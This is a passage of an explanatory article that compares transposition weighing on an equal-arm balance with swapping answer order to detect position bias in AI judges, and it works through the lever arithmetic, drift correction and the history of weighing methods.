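# Swapping sides to expose bias: from the equal-arm balance to AI judges

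## What are an equal-arm balance and an AI judge, and what do they have in common?

An equal-arm balance compares the weights of two loads. Its beam pivots at the centre, has a pan hanging from each end, and tips towards the heavier pan. An AI judge is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Typically it receives a question and two answers and replies with the label of the answer it rates higher.

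An equal-arm balance and an AI judge both compare two things that occupy different places, and in both the result may depend on which thing is in which place. A traditional check on a balance is to exchange the loads and weigh again. Researchers who use AI judges now do something similar by swapping the two answers and running the judge again.

### The equal-arm balance

*Testing of Weighing Equipment* (Smith, 1945), a manual for US scale inspectors, called the equal-arm balance the earliest weighing machine on record. Egyptian balance weights survive from about 2600 BC. In modern times, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a mechanical equal-arm balance for some 40 years to compare masses of up to 1,134 kg, and Chesnutwood reported that no digital instrument had yet matched its sensitivity and repeatability.

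The balance works by the law of the lever. A load turns a beam more strongly the farther it hangs from the pivot, so what counts is the load multiplied by the length of its arm, meaning its distance from the pivot. The beam is in equilibrium when the two products are equal:

left load × left arm = right load × right arm

With arms of 8 and 2 units, for example, 1 pound on the long arm holds up 4 pounds on the short one. Equal arms balance only when their loads are equal. The strength of gravity doesn't affect the result, because it pulls on both pans alike. As Smith points out, a 1-pound weight balances the same amount of goods on a mountain top as at sea level.

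All of this depends on the lengths of the arms. In a modern balance the beam turns on a knife-edge, a sharpened piece of hard steel or agate, and the pans hang from two more. These edges make each force act along a definite line, which gives each arm a definite length, but the two lengths can still differ. Smith notes that manufacturers can find it quite difficult to set the edges at exactly the designed distances.

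Besides the lever law, a balance depends on the position of the beam's centre of gravity. It has to lie below the pivot, so that any tilt raises it and gravity pulls the beam back. Otherwise a beam with slightly unequal loads would topple over instead of tilting a little. Smith suggests demonstrating this with a long strip of wood on the blade of a knife. Set on its edge across the blade, the strip falls. With a notch in the middle just deep enough for the blade to sit slightly above the strip's centre of gravity, the strip balances and swings slowly, and a slight touch at one end moves it a long way. A deeper notch makes it swing faster, but it then takes more pressure to tilt, so a more sensitive balance swings more slowly.

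An equal-arm balance can be used to weigh an object in two ways. The National Bureau of Standards' *A Primer for Mass Metrology* (1984) describes the simpler one, called direct weighing. The operator notes where the pointer rests with both pans empty, puts the unknown load in one pan, and adds standard weights to the other until the pointer returns to the same place. The load's weight is the sum of the standard weights. Metrologists call this a null method, and the pointer only has to show when the beam is back where it started.

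Alternatively, the operator can stop adding weights when the beam is nearly level and read the deflection, which is how far the pointer rests from centre. For small tilts, the deflection is proportional to the remaining difference between the loads. To convert scale divisions into milligrams, the operator adds a small weight of known mass, called the sensitivity weight, and notes how far the pointer moves. If 10 mg moves it 4 divisions, one division corresponds to 2.5 mg, and a pointer resting 2 divisions off centre indicates a difference of 5 mg. According to the primer, operators should repeat this step at every measurement, because on most sensitive balances the conversion factor holds only for a short time and over part of the scale.

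Reading the pointer takes some care because the beam may swing for a long time. NIST's *Good Measurement Practice for Reading Turning Points on an Equal-Arm Balance* (2019) has the operator record the ends of the swing instead of waiting for it to stop. In its worked example, on a scale from 0 to 20, the pointer turns at 15.5, 4.3, 15.4 and 4.4. The operator discards the first reading, averages the two low ones and adds the remaining high one, which gives 19.75. Half of that, about 9.9, is where the pointer would come to rest.

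### The AI judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of AI judges. They studied them because open-ended questions have no answer key, and human ratings are slow and expensive. They found that the verdicts of GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

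A judge can also score a single answer, with or without a model solution to compare it against. Zheng and colleagues saw drawbacks to both comparing pairs and scoring single answers. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models (10 models make 45 pairs, 100 models make 4,950), so comparing every pair soon becomes impractical. Single scores may miss small differences between two answers, and they are likely to shift more with a different judge. Metrologists have a similar reason to like comparisons. According to the National Bureau of Standards, the best balances determine the difference between two readings far more accurately than either reading alone.

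The prompt for a pairwise comparison is ordinary text. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) prints one in full. It begins by instructing the model to act as an objective arbiter, to consider helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and level of detail, and not to let the order of presentation or the length of the text affect the result. The user's question follows, then the answers of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", with a line of text marking where each answer starts and ends. The model writes an explanation and ends with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Nothing in the mechanism forces the model to follow the instruction about order.

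The first answer shown to the judge is in the first slot, and the other is in the second. The letters A and B label the slots, so an answer's letter changes when it moves. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One model answers "5050", and another gives the same result with the formula. The judge picks B. When the two answers swap places, the judge picks B again, so it has chosen whichever answer was in the second slot.

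A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, so a researcher with access to those numbers can see whether the judge's answer of B came out at 51% or at 99%. The letter alone is like the direction in which a balance's beam tips, and the probability is like the size of the deflection, though there is no sensitivity weight to calibrate it. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that these probabilities can also depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first, and gives its rival 60% when the rival comes first. The two figures add up to 130%, but they would add up to 100% if order made no difference.

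One use of these verdicts is in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing models. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models carry out work tasks from 44 occupations, with access to a computer and the web. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, there are 220 tasks, and a panel of judges scores the models' work by pairwise comparison. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

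Other rankings use the closely related Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and calculates the probability of a win from the difference between two scores. *OSCAR* (2026) describes this as the way researchers combine verdicts, often from several judges, into a ranking. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that, on questions with known answers, rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy, which suggests that such rankings reward more than style.

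A judge's verdicts also shape new models. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many training methods learn what to reward from comparisons between two answers, which may come from a person, a separate reward model or an AI judge. Training pushes the new model towards whatever the judge rewards, so an error affects the model itself as well as its ranking. In *Focal Reward* (2026), the training system puts each pair to the judge in both orders and averages the scores. The comparison prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead puts the model's own answer first and a high-quality reference answer second, and tells the judge to avoid position bias. If the judge still favours the first slot, the model's answer benefits every time.

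### Systematic and random error

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard vocabulary maintained by a joint committee of international bodies. This vocabulary (JCGM, 2012) defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. It defines bias as an estimate of a systematic error.

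If a balance has a left arm 200.0 mm long and a right arm 200.1 mm long, then by the lever law, 1,000 g of standard weights on the right will balance 1,000.5 g on the left. An operator who puts the unknown load on the left will get a result that is half a gram too low every time, which is a systematic error. Repeated weighings of the same load will also differ slightly because of the table, the air conditioning or the operator's hands. This scatter is random error, and the National Bureau of Standards advises that ten repetitions usually give a respectable estimate of its size.

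An AI judge also makes both systematic and random errors. Leaning towards one slot is a systematic error, which Zheng and colleagues named position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated this bias for three judges and found that they leaned towards the second slot, by amounts ranging from negligible to strong. Random error arises because a language model commonly picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce A on one run and B on the next. Shi and colleagues measured this by giving each judge the same prompt three times and taking the share of the most frequent verdict, so two As and a B give two thirds. They concluded that the position bias of capable judges does not come from chance variation.

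Repetition reduces random error but not systematic error. Averaging 100 independent weighings cuts the random error to a tenth of that of a single weighing, but leaves the half-gram error from the unequal arms unchanged. Likewise, running a judge 100 times on the same prompt gives a very precise record of its verdict in that order, including any bias the order causes. JCGM notes that one can correct for a known systematic error. Finding its size first requires changing something about the measurement.

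### Odds and log-odds

A lean in a judge's probabilities is harder to picture than a lean of half a gram, and probability is an awkward scale for it. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability that an answer wins | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
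| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |

Influences are easier to add in log-odds than in probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 100%. An influence that adds 25 percentage points can raise an answer from 50% to 75%, but it can't raise one from 90% to 115%. Log-odds have no upper limit. Adding 1.10 to the log-odds takes an answer from 50% to 75%, and adding 1.10 again takes it from 75% to 90%. The second step is smaller in percentage points, but both steps triple the odds.

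Log-odds also behave like the pointer of a balance. They are zero when neither side has the advantage, and they change sign when calculated for the other side. If one answer has a 75% chance of winning, its log-odds are 1.10, and its rival, with a 25% chance, has log-odds of −1.10. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a win are the difference between the two answers' scores, much as a balance's deflection is proportional to the difference between two masses.

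### Two things in two positions

An equal-arm balance compares loads in its left and right pans, and an AI judge compares answers in a first and second slot. In both cases, the result combines any real difference between the two things with an effect of their positions, and a single result is not enough to separate them. A level beam may mean equal loads on equal arms, or unequal loads on arms whose lengths compensate. A probability of 60% for the answer in the first slot may mean that this answer is slightly better, or that the answers are equally good and the judge tends to prefer whichever comes first.

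Swapping sides is appealing because it changes only the positions of the things being compared. A kilogram has the same mass in either pan, and an answer is equally accurate whether it appears first or second. If the result changes by more than random scatter can explain, the change comes from the instrument. This test doesn't require knowing the true mass or the right verdict, so it is especially useful for AI judges, which people often use where no answer key exists.

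Swapping the loads on an equal-arm balance shows whether the arms are unequal, and the two readings together let the operator remove the effect from the result. This works because the arms stay the same when the loads change places. Zheng and colleagues suspected that an AI judge's position bias comes from its training data or from processing text left to right, but they did not settle the question. So it isn't clear whether the bias stays the same when the answers are swapped, or from one pair of answers to the next, and swapping may only show that a judge is inconsistent without correcting its verdict.

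## What does exchanging the loads on a balance reveal and cancel?

After exchanging the loads on a balance, an operator has two readings, and how to combine them depends on the fault. If one pan is too heavy, the average of the two readings is exact. If the arms have different lengths, the exact answer is the square root of their product. If the operator reads a pointer instead of adding weights until the beam is level, half the difference between the readings gives the difference between the loads.

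Metrologists call this procedure transposition weighing. The main alternative is substitution weighing, in which the two loads are weighed one at a time in the same pan, against a counterweight in the other. Both methods cancel the balance's fault, but transposition also measures it and needs fewer readings for the same precision.

### One pan is heavier

Suppose the arms are equal but the left pan is heavier than the right by m. An operator puts an object of weight W in the left pan and adds standard weights to the right pan until the beam is level. The standards balance both the object and the extra weight of the left pan, so they total W + m. When the object is in the right pan and the standards are in the left, the left pan's extra weight helps balance the object, so the standards total only W − m.

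The arithmetic mean of the two readings, W + m and W − m, is exactly the true weight W, and half their difference is the fault m. If the object weighs 1,000 g and the left pan is 5 g too heavy, the readings are 1,005 g and 995 g. Their mean is 1,000 g, and half their difference is 5 g.

An operator could also find this fault without exchanging anything, because the beam tips when both pans are empty. Putting 5 g in the right pan would level it.

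### The arms are unequal

Unequal arms are harder to notice. An empty balance with one longer arm can still hang level if the pan on the shorter arm is heavy enough to compensate. The fault appears only when the pans are loaded.

Let r be the length of the left arm divided by the length of the right arm. By the law of the lever, if the object is on the left and standards weighing S₁ level the beam from the right, then

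W × left arm = S₁ × right arm, so S₁ = W × r

After the exchange, the object is on the right and standards weighing S₂ are on the left:

S₂ × left arm = W × right arm, so S₂ = W ÷ r

One reading is too high by the factor r, and the other is too low by the same factor. Multiplying them removes r and leaves W², so the true weight is the square root of S₁ × S₂, the geometric mean of the two readings. Dividing the higher reading by the lower removes W and leaves r², which shows how unequal the arms are.

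For example, if the left arm is 10% longer than the right, r is 1.1. A 1,000 g object then gives readings of 1,100 g on the left and 909.1 g on the right. The geometric mean is exactly 1,000 g, but the arithmetic mean is about 1,004.5 g. The arithmetic mean is too high because multiplying 1,000 g by 1.1 adds 100 g, while dividing it by 1.1 removes only 90.9 g.

On a logarithmic scale, the errors are equal in size, because multiplying by r becomes adding log r and dividing by r becomes subtracting it. Unequal arms therefore shift the logarithms of the two readings in the same way that a heavy pan shifts the readings themselves. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean of the readings.

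In practice, the choice between the two means rarely matters. Unequal arms cause an error of only a few millionths of the load on a good balance, but up to two ten-thousandths on a poor one, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Method of Calibrating Weights for Piston Gages* (1971), a guide to checking the weights used in certain pressure gauges. At that limit, a single weighing of a 1 kg object is wrong by 0.2 g, but the arithmetic mean of both weighings is wrong by only 0.02 mg, because its error depends on the square of the inequality between the arms.

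A balance may have both faults at once. The table shows the readings for a 1,000 g object. In the last row, the left arm is 10% longer and the empty beam needs 5 g on the right to level it.

| Fault | Object on left (g) | Object on right (g) | Arithmetic mean (g) | Geometric mean (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pan 5 g heavier | 1,005.00 | 995.00 | 1,000.00 | 999.99 |
| Left arm 10% longer, level when empty | 1,100.00 | 909.09 | 1,004.55 | 1,000.00 |
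| Left arm 10% longer, not level when empty | 1,105.00 | 904.55 | 1,004.77 | 999.76 |

Neither mean is exact in the last row, because two readings cannot determine three unknowns: the weight, the ratio of the arms and the imbalance of the empty beam. Leveling the empty beam first leaves the ratio of the arms as the only source of error.

### The trader who weighs half in each pan

An old puzzle depends on the difference between the two means. A trader's balance hangs level when empty but has unequal arms. A customer orders 2 kg of tea. The trader knows about the fault and tries to be fair, so he weighs out half of the order in the left pan and half in the right, using a 1 kg weight both times. Does either of them gain?

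If a merchant sells 2 kg of tea by balancing it against a 1 kg weight twice, once in each pan, unequal arms favor the customer. For example, if the left arm is 10% longer, it takes 909.1 g of tea to balance the weight when the tea is in the left pan and 1,100 g when it is in the right. The customer gets 2,009.1 g instead of 2,000 g.

The trader gives away extra goods no matter which arm is longer. The two portions weigh 1/r and r kilograms, so together they exceed 2 kg by (r − 1)²/r, which is positive unless the arms are equal. The loss shrinks quickly as the arms become closer in length, and is only about 0.1 g when they differ by 1%.

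If the trader's balance had equal arms and one heavy pan, his plan would work. One portion would be too small by the extra weight of the pan, the other would be too large by the same amount, and the total would be 2 kg. He wrongly assumed that the errors from unequal arms also cancel when the two portions are added.

### Reading the pointer

When two loads are nearly equal, an operator can leave the beam slightly tilted and read the pointer. Call the loads A and B, and suppose that the reading rises when the left pan gets heavier. With A on the left and B on the right, the reading is

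O₁ = k(A − B) + z

Here k is the number of scale divisions that the pointer moves for each unit of mass, and z is where it would rest if the loads were equal. On a perfect balance z would be the centre of the scale, but a heavy pan, unequal arms or a badly placed scale can all move it. With the loads exchanged, the reading is

O₂ = k(B − A) + z

Exchanging the loads reverses the sign of A − B but leaves z unchanged. Subtracting the second reading from the first therefore cancels z and leaves 2k(A − B). Adding the two readings cancels the load difference and leaves 2z.

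Suppose 10 mg moves the pointer 4 divisions, so k is 0.4 divisions per milligram. The centre of the scale is at 10, but a fault in the balance puts z at 11. If A is 5 mg heavier than B, the readings are 13 and 9. An operator who took only the first reading would see the pointer 3 divisions above the centre and conclude that A was 7.5 mg heavier. Half the difference between the readings is 2 divisions, which correctly gives 5 mg. Half their sum is 11, so the fault shifts the pointer by 1 division, equivalent to 2.5 mg.

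In the earlier cases, both readings were weights of the same object, so their average gave the object's weight and their difference gave the fault. A pointer instead shows how much heavier the left side is than the right. Because A is on the left in one reading and B is on the left in the other, the difference between the readings now gives the comparison between A and B, and the sum gives the fault.

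The National Bureau of Standards derives the same result for an equal-arm balance, taking z to be the reading with both pans empty. Since z cancels, the operator does not need to read the empty balance.

### Why unequal arms still cancel

With unequal arms, z is no longer the reading of the empty balance, because it depends on the load. To see why, let the left arm have length a + d and the right arm a − d. The turning effect on the left minus the turning effect on the right is

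A(a + d) − B(a − d) = a(A − B) + d(A + B)

After the exchange it is

B(a + d) − A(a − d) = a(B − A) + d(A + B)

The first term on the right-hand side of each equation compares the loads, and it changes sign when they swap sides. The second term is the error from the arms. It grows with the total load, A + B, which is the same whichever load is on the left, so the error favours the same side by the same amount in both weighings. It therefore belongs to z, and cancels with the rest of z when the operator subtracts the readings.

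The effect can be large. If the left arm is 200.1 mm long and the right arm is 200.0 mm, d is 0.05 mm. With 1 kg in each pan, the error is equivalent to an extra 0.5 g on the left. It falls to 0.05 g with 100 g in each pan, and to zero with empty pans.

Setting the empty balance to zero does not correct for unequal arms. Biêtry (1957), in *Warum Substitutionswägung?* ("Why substitution weighing?"), made this point about the small adjusting weight that many balances carry on a screw. The adjusting weight has a fixed turning effect, but the error from the arms grows with the load, so any setting of the screw is right for only one load. Operators normally set it with the pans empty, before they know how much the object weighs.

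Biêtry also showed that the sensitivity k generally depends on the total load. k would be constant if the three knife-edges lay exactly in a straight line, but wear and the bending of the beam prevent this. Exchanging the loads leaves the total unchanged, so k is the same in both readings.

### From divisions to grams

If A is the unknown weight and B is the standard, the formula for a calibration is

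A = B + K(O₁ − O₂)/2

K is the mass that corresponds to one division, or 1/k. To find it, the operator leaves the loads where they are after the second reading, adds a sensitivity weight of known mass s to the left pan and takes a third reading, O₃. The pointer has moved by O₃ − O₂ divisions, so

K = s/(O₃ − O₂)

In the example above, a 10 mg sensitivity weight would move the pointer from 9 to 13. K is then 2.5 mg per division, and A is heavier than B by 2.5 × (13 − 9)/2, or 5 mg.

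The sensitivity weight has to be large enough to move the pointer clearly but small enough to keep it on the scale. The National Bureau of Standards recommends a weight between a fifth and a half of the scale's range, and at least twice the largest difference between the weights being compared.

An error in K has little effect on the result because K multiplies only the small difference between the loads. The unequal arms cause a slight error in K, since the sensitivity weight hangs from one arm, whose length differs slightly from the average of the two. With arms of 200.1 and 200.0 mm, K is wrong by 1 part in 4,000. If the loads differ by 10 mg, this makes the result wrong by 0.0025 mg, whereas a single uncorrected weighing of a kilogram would be wrong by half a gram.

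NIST's *Recommended Standard Operations Procedure for Weighing by Transposition* includes a completed data sheet from 26 August 1986, when an operator compared a 1,000-pound weight with standards of the same nominal weight. The operator put small weights of about 3.6 pounds on each side to keep the pointer on the scale. Each reading is the sum of a low and a high turning point, so it is twice the pointer's resting position.

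| Weighing | Left side | Right side | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test weight + 3.617 lb | Standards + 3.625 lb | 20.35 |
| 2 | Standards + 3.625 lb | Test weight + 3.612 lb | 19.75 |
| 3 | As in 2, with 0.01 lb added | As in 2 | 24.30 |

The sensitivity weight of 0.01 lb changed the reading by 4.55 units, so K is about 0.0022 lb per unit. Half the difference between the first two readings is 0.3 units, or 0.00066 lb. On average, the standards carried 0.0105 lb more in small weights than the test weight did, and the standards were 0.0047 lb above their nominal value. Adding these three figures to the nominal 1,000 lb gives a test weight of 1,000.0159 lb, with an uncertainty of 0.0092 lb.

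The fault of the balance can be calculated from the same readings, although the data sheet doesn't require it. After allowing for the small weights, z is about 18.9, compared with 20 at the centre of the scale. The difference is equivalent to 0.0024 lb, or 2.4 parts in a million of the load. The exchange can't show how much of this comes from the arms, the pans or the scale, because all of them contribute to the same z. A single exchange also doesn't remove an error that drifts between the two readings.

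### Substitution weighing

In substitution weighing, the operator puts the unknown weight in one pan and balances it with a counterweight in the other. The operator then replaces the unknown weight with standard weights, adding them until the beam returns to the same position. The unknown weight and the standards have balanced the same counterweight from the same arm, so they must be equal, regardless of how long either arm is or what the counterweight weighs.

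The trader in the puzzle could have used this method by balancing the 1 kg weight against sand, then replacing the weight with tea until the beam was level again. This would give him exactly 1 kg of tea, and doing it twice would fill the order.

*Weighing by Substitution*, by Briggs and Gordon, describes how the US Bureau of Standards used the method on a compound-lever scale, in which a chain of levers lets a small counterweight balance a heavy load. The scale was wrong by 3 or 4 pounds when it weighed a 10,000-pound load directly. By substitution, the bureau used it to adjust 10,000-pound weights with an uncertainty of 0.04 pounds. The loads on such a scale can't be exchanged, because the counterweight side has no room for a 10,000-pound weight and needs only a small fraction of that weight to balance the platform.

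Substitution therefore works on more kinds of scale than transposition, but it reveals less. If the counterweight is T, the two pointer readings are k(A − T) + z and k(B − T) + z. Subtracting them gives k(A − B), which cancels both the counterweight and the fault, z. Adding them does not isolate z, because T is still in the sum. An operator who doesn't know the counterweight's exact mass can't tell a fault in the balance from a counterweight that is slightly too heavy or too light.

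### Why one exchange is worth four substitutions

Transposition is also more precise. One transposition has the same precision as the average of four substitutions on the same balance.

Exchanging the loads moves the pointer twice as far as substituting one for the other. If A is 5 mg heavier than B, replacing A with B in one pan takes 5 mg off that side, while exchanging them also adds 5 mg to the other side. The difference between the two readings is k(A − B) in a substitution and 2k(A − B) in a transposition.

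Meanwhile, the random error in the readings stays the same. If repeated readings scatter with standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The operator converts this to an error in mass by dividing by k for a substitution and by 2k for a transposition, so the result of a transposition has half the standard deviation.

Averaging n independent results divides the standard deviation by √n, so halving it takes four substitutions. Four substitutions require eight readings, while one transposition requires two, not counting the readings for the sensitivity weight.

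The National Bureau of Standards makes a similar calculation for direct weighing, in which the operator reads the balance empty and then loaded. The random part of the uncertainty is twice as large as for transposition, and the operator must also add the error from unequal arms.

The factor of four applies only to random error in the readings. In the 1986 example, about 0.0062 lb of the uncertainty came from the balance's scatter and 0.0031 lb from the standards. A single substitution would have doubled the first figure and left the second unchanged, for a total of about 0.0154 lb instead of 0.0092 lb. The calculation also assumes the readings scatter equally in both methods. If moving both loads disturbs the beam more than moving one, transposition loses some of its advantage.

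### Who introduced the two methods?

Transposition weighing is often named after the German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, and substitution weighing after the French scientist Jean-Charles de Borda (1733-1799). Gauss was not the first to think of transposition, however. *Erhard Mettler and his balances (1945-1980)* (2024), a history of a Swiss manufacturer's instruments, traces it to a memoir on the nature of water that the chemist Antoine Lavoisier published in 1773, four years before Gauss was born. Lavoisier may not have invented the method either, since mentioning it in print doesn't show that it was new.

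Gauss still did much for precise weighing. Hentschel's *Gauß, Meyerstein and Hanoverian precision weights and measures* describes how the government of Hanover asked Gauss to develop new standards after a law of August 1836. He and the instrument maker Moritz Meyerstein produced two copies of the Hanoverian pound that were accurate to less than a milligram, or about 2 parts in a million. Unequal arms alone can cause an error a hundred times larger, so weighing this precisely depends on a method that cancels that error.

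Borda has a better claim to substitution, though the evidence that he was first is thin. Khantine-Langlois (2018), in *120 years before the Mettler's one, the Bochkoltz's balance*, dates the method to the 18th century and reports only that people attribute it to him. Jean-Baptiste Biot's physics treatise of 1816 contains an early textbook description. In a speech in Borda's honour for the French Academy of Sciences, Fichot (1933) remarked that physicists met Borda's method at the start of their training. According to PATSTEC, a French programme for preserving scientific instruments, the 1920 curriculum also required pupils to know it for their school certificate.

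French writers call Borda's method "double weighing", though the name would fit transposition just as well. In the version Khantine-Langlois describes, the operator first balances a fixed counterweight with standard weights alone. The operator then adds the object to the pan holding the standards and removes standards until the beam is level again. The removed standards weigh the same as the object, and the total load on the beam is the same at both steps.

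A student in Paris, Wilhelm Bochkoltz, built this procedure into an instrument in 1832. His balance had a permanent counterweight at one end of the beam and an upper and a lower pan at the other. The upper pan held standard weights that matched the counterweight. To weigh an object, the operator put it in the lower pan and took weights out of the upper one. The Paris Mint tried the balance for a month and found it as good as the best available, but its swings were too slow for rapid work. Khantine-Langlois knew of only one surviving example, in Lyon.

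The idea took more than a century to succeed commercially. Erhard Mettler's company completed its first substitution balance at the end of 1946. Its knobs let the user add and remove the internal weights without opening the case. The company sold 34 in 1947 and 200 the next year. According to *Erhard Mettler and his balances*, the principle was by then so old that no patent protected it, and competitors eventually copied it.

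Transposition cancels the error from unequal arms just as well as substitution does, although Biêtry, writing while these balances were spreading, concluded that only substitution made accurate weighing possible. He was right that substitution has a practical advantage when the beam always carries its full load. The sensitivity then stays the same from one object to the next, so the manufacturer can mark the scale directly in units of mass. With transposition on an ordinary balance, a heavier object changes the sensitivity, which the operator then has to measure again.

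## How do laboratories check that a position error is stable enough to correct?

Exchanging the loads cancels a balance's fault only if the fault is the same in both readings. When the fault drifts at a steady rate, an operator can cancel the drift by taking four readings in the right order. When the fault depends on where each weight sits, the operator can move the weights through several positions and check whether one fixed error per position accounts for all the measurements.

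Moving the weights is necessary because a position error, like any systematic error, survives repetition.

### Drift between the readings

NIST warns that its single-transposition procedure does not eliminate linear drift, meaning a change at a steady rate. Drift matters because the readings take time. In the 1986 weighing of the 1,000-pound weight, the times on the data sheet are 25 minutes apart.

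Heat is the usual cause. It can build up inside the instrument (NIST, *Drift*) or come from the operator's body and from handling the weights (NIST, *Measurement Process Characterization*). Almer, Bowman and colleagues (1964) explain in *A Direct-Reading Two-Knife 50-Pound Balance of High Precision* that a change in the temperature difference along a beam changes the ratio of its arms. Brass lengthens by about 19 millionths per degree Celsius, so if one brass arm becomes 0.01 °C warmer than the other, the error for a 1 kg load changes by about 0.2 mg. Almer and colleagues recommend a short, solid beam, in which the temperature evens out quickly. They also note that a balance has to be stable only for as long as one weighing takes, so a gradual change over several months makes no difference.

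If the pointer drifts upwards by c divisions between the two readings of a transposition, the difference between them is 2k(A − B) − c instead of 2k(A − B), and the operator mistakes the drift for a difference between the loads. In the earlier example, A was 5 mg heavier than B and the readings were 13 and 9. With a drift of 0.4 divisions, the second reading is 9.4, and A appears to be only 4.5 mg heavier. Repeating the exchange in the same order gives 4.5 mg again.

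### Double transposition

The remedy is to make the second exchange in the opposite direction. After the first two readings, the operator adds the sensitivity weight M to the left pan and takes a third reading. Then the operator exchanges A and B back, leaving M where it is, and takes a fourth reading. The last column of the table continues the example with a sensitivity weight of 10 mg.

| Observation | Left pan | Right pan | Reading | Example |
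|---|---|---|---|---|
| O₁ | A | B | k(A − B) + z | 13.0 |
| O₂ | B | A | −k(A − B) + z + c | 9.4 |
| O₃ | B + M | A | −k(A − B) + kM + z + 2c | 13.8 |
| O₄ | A + M | B | k(A − B) + kM + z + 3c | 18.2 |

Subtracting within each exchange gives

O₁ − O₂ = 2k(A − B) − c

O₄ − O₃ = 2k(A − B) + c

The fault z cancels in both lines, and the sensitivity weight cancels in the second. The drift has opposite signs in the two lines because A was on the left first in one exchange and last in the other. Adding the lines therefore removes it:

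O₁ − O₂ + O₄ − O₃ = 4k(A − B)

Dividing by 4 and multiplying by K, the mass per division, gives the formula in the calibration manual *TB 9-6670-254-50*:

A = B + K(O₁ − O₂ + O₄ − O₃)/4

In the example, the two differences are 3.6 and 4.4 divisions. They add up to 8, and a quarter of that is 2 divisions, or 5 mg. The first exchange alone would have given 4.5 mg and the second 5.5 mg.

This calculation uses the correct K of 2.5 mg per division. An operator who works out K from the second and third readings, as in a single transposition, gets 10/4.4, or about 2.27, because the pointer drifted between them. The final result would again be about 4.5 mg. Davis (1987), in *Note on the Choice of a Sensitivity Weight In Precision Weighing*, points out this problem for double substitution, in which the operator weighs each load twice in the same pan. The solution he gives also works for double transposition:

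K = 2M/(O₁ − 3O₂ + 3O₃ − O₄)

Here the denominator is 8, so K is 2.5 and the result is 5 mg.

The drift cancels in K only if the readings are evenly spaced. It cancels in the difference between the loads as long as the pointer drifts equally during the two exchanges. NIST's *SOP 4 Double Substitution* (2019) tells operators to weigh at regular intervals. Adding the small sensitivity weight is quicker than exchanging two large weights, so operators usually have to wait before taking the next reading. Davis avoids the wait by adding a fifth reading, taken after the operator removes the sensitivity weight. The drift then cancels if it is the same during both exchanges, and the same while adding the sensitivity weight as while removing it.

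Double transposition still fails if the drift is uneven. If the pointer moves 0.4 divisions during the first exchange but only 0.2 during the second, the result is wrong by 0.05 divisions, or about 0.1 mg. The operator can't detect this error, because four readings are just enough to determine the four unknowns (the difference between the loads, the sensitivity, the fault and the drift), so some steady drift always fits them perfectly. To test whether the drift is steady, the operator needs more readings than unknowns.

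### Using the residuals

With extra measurements, usually no set of values fits them all exactly. The operator finds the best-fitting values and looks at the residuals, the differences between the measurements and what those values predict. If the assumptions hold, the residuals should be about as large as the instrument's random error.

The National Bureau of Standards' *NBS Technical Note 844* (1974) gives an example with gauge blocks, which are standards of length. The operator compared two master blocks and two test blocks in pairs. Four blocks make six pairs, but no order of six comparisons cancels a steady drift, so the bureau used eight. The residuals had a standard deviation of 0.36 millionths of an inch, close to the usual 0.32. If it had reached about 0.58, the operator would have rejected the measurements and started again.

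The bureau also required a check of the measured difference between the two master blocks against the accepted value from earlier work. The measured difference was −0.50 millionths of an inch and the accepted value was −0.13, which was well within the permitted range. This check is necessary because the comparisons can agree with each other, and so leave small residuals, even when an error affects them all consistently.

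The bureau warned against assuming that drift stays steady over a long series of measurements. In its experience, the assumption seldom holds for as many as 20 measurements.

### Position errors in automatic comparators

Many laboratories now compare weights by substitution on an automatic mass comparator, in which a turntable or robotic arm places the weights one after another on a single pan. This removes the error from unequal arms, but a weight's place on the turntable affects where it lands on the pan, which can change the reading.

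A weight that sits off centre pulls the pan slightly to one side, which can change the reading. The effect grows with the load. Manufacturers reduce it by hanging the pan from a gimbal, a pivoted mount that lets the load centre itself, but a gimbal always has some friction. The reading can also change if the springs inside the measuring cell are not quite parallel, or if the pan is not quite parallel to the turntable. Wear can make all of these problems worse.

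One response to a position error is to adjust the instrument. *Design and Initial Test of the Weighing Unit* (2026) describes how researchers building a tabletop balance at Tsinghua University fitted an enlarged pan and put a 100 g weight on each of its four corners in turn. After an initial adjustment, the four readings agreed to within 1 mg.

To deal with position error, a laboratory could put every weight in every position and average the results, much as an operator does in transposition weighing, but this takes too long for routine work. It could also quote a larger uncertainty, but that may be more than its customers can accept. In *Determination of the position error in automatic mass comparators*, Malengo and Torchio (2025), of Italy's national metrology institute, instead measured the error so that a laboratory can subtract it. They found little published guidance on how to do this.

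They assume that each reading is the sum of the weight's mass and an error that belongs to the position:

reading = mass + position error

If A is in position 1 and B is in position 2, the measured difference is therefore (A − B) + (p₁ − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the position errors. (Malengo and Torchio also correct for the buoyancy of the air, which lifts bulkier weights slightly more.) Each comparison gives one equation of this kind. Together the equations form a table called the design matrix, with one row per comparison and one column per unknown. Three of its rows are:

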